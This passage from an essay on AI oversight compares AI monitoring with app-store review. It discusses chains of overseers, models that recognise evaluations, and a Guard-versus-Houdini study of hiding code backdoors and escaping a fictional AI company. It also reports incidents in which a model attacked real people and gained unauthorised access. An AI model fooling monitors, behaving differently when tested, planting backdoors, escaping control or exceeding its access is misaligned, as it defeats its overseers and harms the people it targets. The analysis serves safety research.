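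Extra reviewers of the same submission help only if they fail on different cases, but a chain of oversight needs every step to succeed, so it is more likely to work if the steps fail on the same cases. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, the chance that all three succeed is 73% when their failures are independent and 90% when they always fail together. The more harmful overlap in a chain is between the failures of an overseer and those of the model it judges, because it makes each step less likely to succeed.

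A developer can measure the overlap using flaws found in some other way, such as by running the code or investigating an incident.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers can score a debate or a weak supervisor because they already know the right answers to the test questions. Scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, so good test results don't establish how often it would miss errors there.

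Developers can plant test cases for a monitor, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

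A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would in real use. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits to see whether this suspicion had an effect. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% could include cases where the model became more cautious, became less cautious or changed in some other way.

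How often a model suspects a test matters as much in real use as in tests. A model that suspects a test in 96% of tests and 96% of real sessions can't use its suspicion to behave well only when it is being checked. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests but 5% of real sessions, it can tell tests from real use about as well as a web page that cloaks. A developer could measure both rates and see whether the model's behaviour changes with its suspicion.

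### Reviewers that are weaker than the submitter

The failures above can all happen when the reviewer is as capable as the submitter. Engels and colleagues study what happens when it isn't. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep a system under control, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard and is usually more capable. They had models play both roles against one another and used the results to give each model two Elo scores, a kind of rating used in chess. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

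1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal scores, each side wins half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. They expected that below some level of general ability, more of it wouldn't improve skill at a game, as with toddlers playing chess. Above that level, they expected skill to rise in a straight line until it reached a ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Models' results in a simple counting game broadly fitted this pattern.

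#### The four oversight games

| Game | What the Houdini does | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers, who try to vote it out | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for one of two answers before a judge, the Guard | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
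| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The last column gives the estimated chance of success when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability and the developer uses a chain with the best number of steps. With a gap that size, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 10 times out of 11. Success rates fall further as the gap widens.

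Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other figures, but barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. More encouragingly, better debaters did not fool the judges more often. Better judges did well, but Recchia and colleagues suggest this may simply be because they knew more of the answers, since the questions stayed equally difficult.

Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern, since Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. More capable Houdinis produced working faults more often but weren't better at hiding them. That advantage should stop growing once models can produce a working fault almost every time.

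#### When a chain of overseers helps

Each extra step in a chain narrows the gap between an overseer and the model it judges, but adds another contest that the overseer must win. The table applies the researchers' formula to an invented case in which the gap in general ability is 800 points and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles.

| Steps | Guard and Houdini of equal ability are evenly matched | Guard has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
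|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

A chain therefore helps if, between two models of equal ability, catching misbehaviour is easier than hiding it. Without that advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail. Even with a 400-point advantage, the best of these chains fails two times out of three.

The best number of steps also depends on which role gains more from general ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gain more, so the best number rises as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for very large ones.

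Engels and colleagues used results from single contests to calculate how often a chain would succeed, and did not run a chain with real models. They also had to tell the models to play the Houdini, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. The games are simple and the models are now old, so the percentages are poor forecasts. Comparing how well models catch and hide is more useful, because a developer could do this on its own tasks before relying on a chain.

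### Where AI developers have an advantage

When an AI developer retrains a model that misbehaved, the change applies to every copy it runs. The developer also doesn't have to deal with the same agent returning under a new name.

The developer can also put the model back in the same situation to study why it acted as it did. Meta has no comparable way to find out why an advertiser ran a scam. After Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a security test, AISI's researchers ran it in simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

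Developers also keep far more complete records of their models than platforms keep of their submitters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

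Anthropic had missed one of those four in its first, smaller search. The incident happened in January, and the company found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Complete records make it possible to find a missed incident later, but only if someone searches the right ones.

### Where platforms have an advantage

Running many copies of an AI model makes it easier to fix but also makes its faults more widespread. Thousands of advertisers won't all start the same fraud on the same day, but thousands of copies of a model can have the same flaw from the moment the developer releases the model.

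Platforms can also survive a constant rate of failure. An app store that misses 1% of harmful apps can operate for decades with roughly similar losses each year. If one failure could permanently end people's control of an AI system, the same 1% would add up. With a chance *p* of failure each time a developer relies on oversight, the chance of no failure in *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engels and colleagues use this to define a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%:

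half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) × time between occasions

If *p* is 1%, the half-life is 69 occasions. If *p* is 10%, it is fewer than seven. A developer that built a new model every six months, and faced one such occasion with each, would then have about an even chance of losing control within three and a half years. This assumes that *p* stays constant, but a developer might reduce it by learning from near misses or increase it by building more capable models.

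### Two readings of the platforms' record

Platforms give some reason for optimism about imperfect reviewers. App stores regularly approve harmful apps, yet most people can download apps safely because later scans and user reports limit the damage from each miss. AI developers can use later checks too, and they have better records than platforms do and can retrain the submitter. The realistic alternative to an AI reviewer is often a person who just clicks "approve". In Anthropic's experiment, people blocked far fewer of the dangerous commands than auto mode did, so a developer that rejected AI review because it is imperfect could easily end up with worse supervision.

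On a pessimistic reading, platforms have shown that automated review works only where mistakes do little harm and can mostly be reversed. A store usually learns about a harmful app because somebody complains, and it can then remove the app before many more people install it. Platforms also look more successful than they are because their users bear the harm from many of the mistakes. A capable model that hid its aims might prompt no complaints, and if it was already overseeing other models, it could also approve their misbehaviour.

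The optimistic reading is the better guide for an agent that edits files under version control, where a team can find a bad change and restore the old version. It is a poor guide for deciding whether to let a new model oversee its successor, because no app store lets an approved app review the next one. The model's developer could still withdraw a bad overseer, but would first have to discover the problem through a check that doesn't depend on that overseer.
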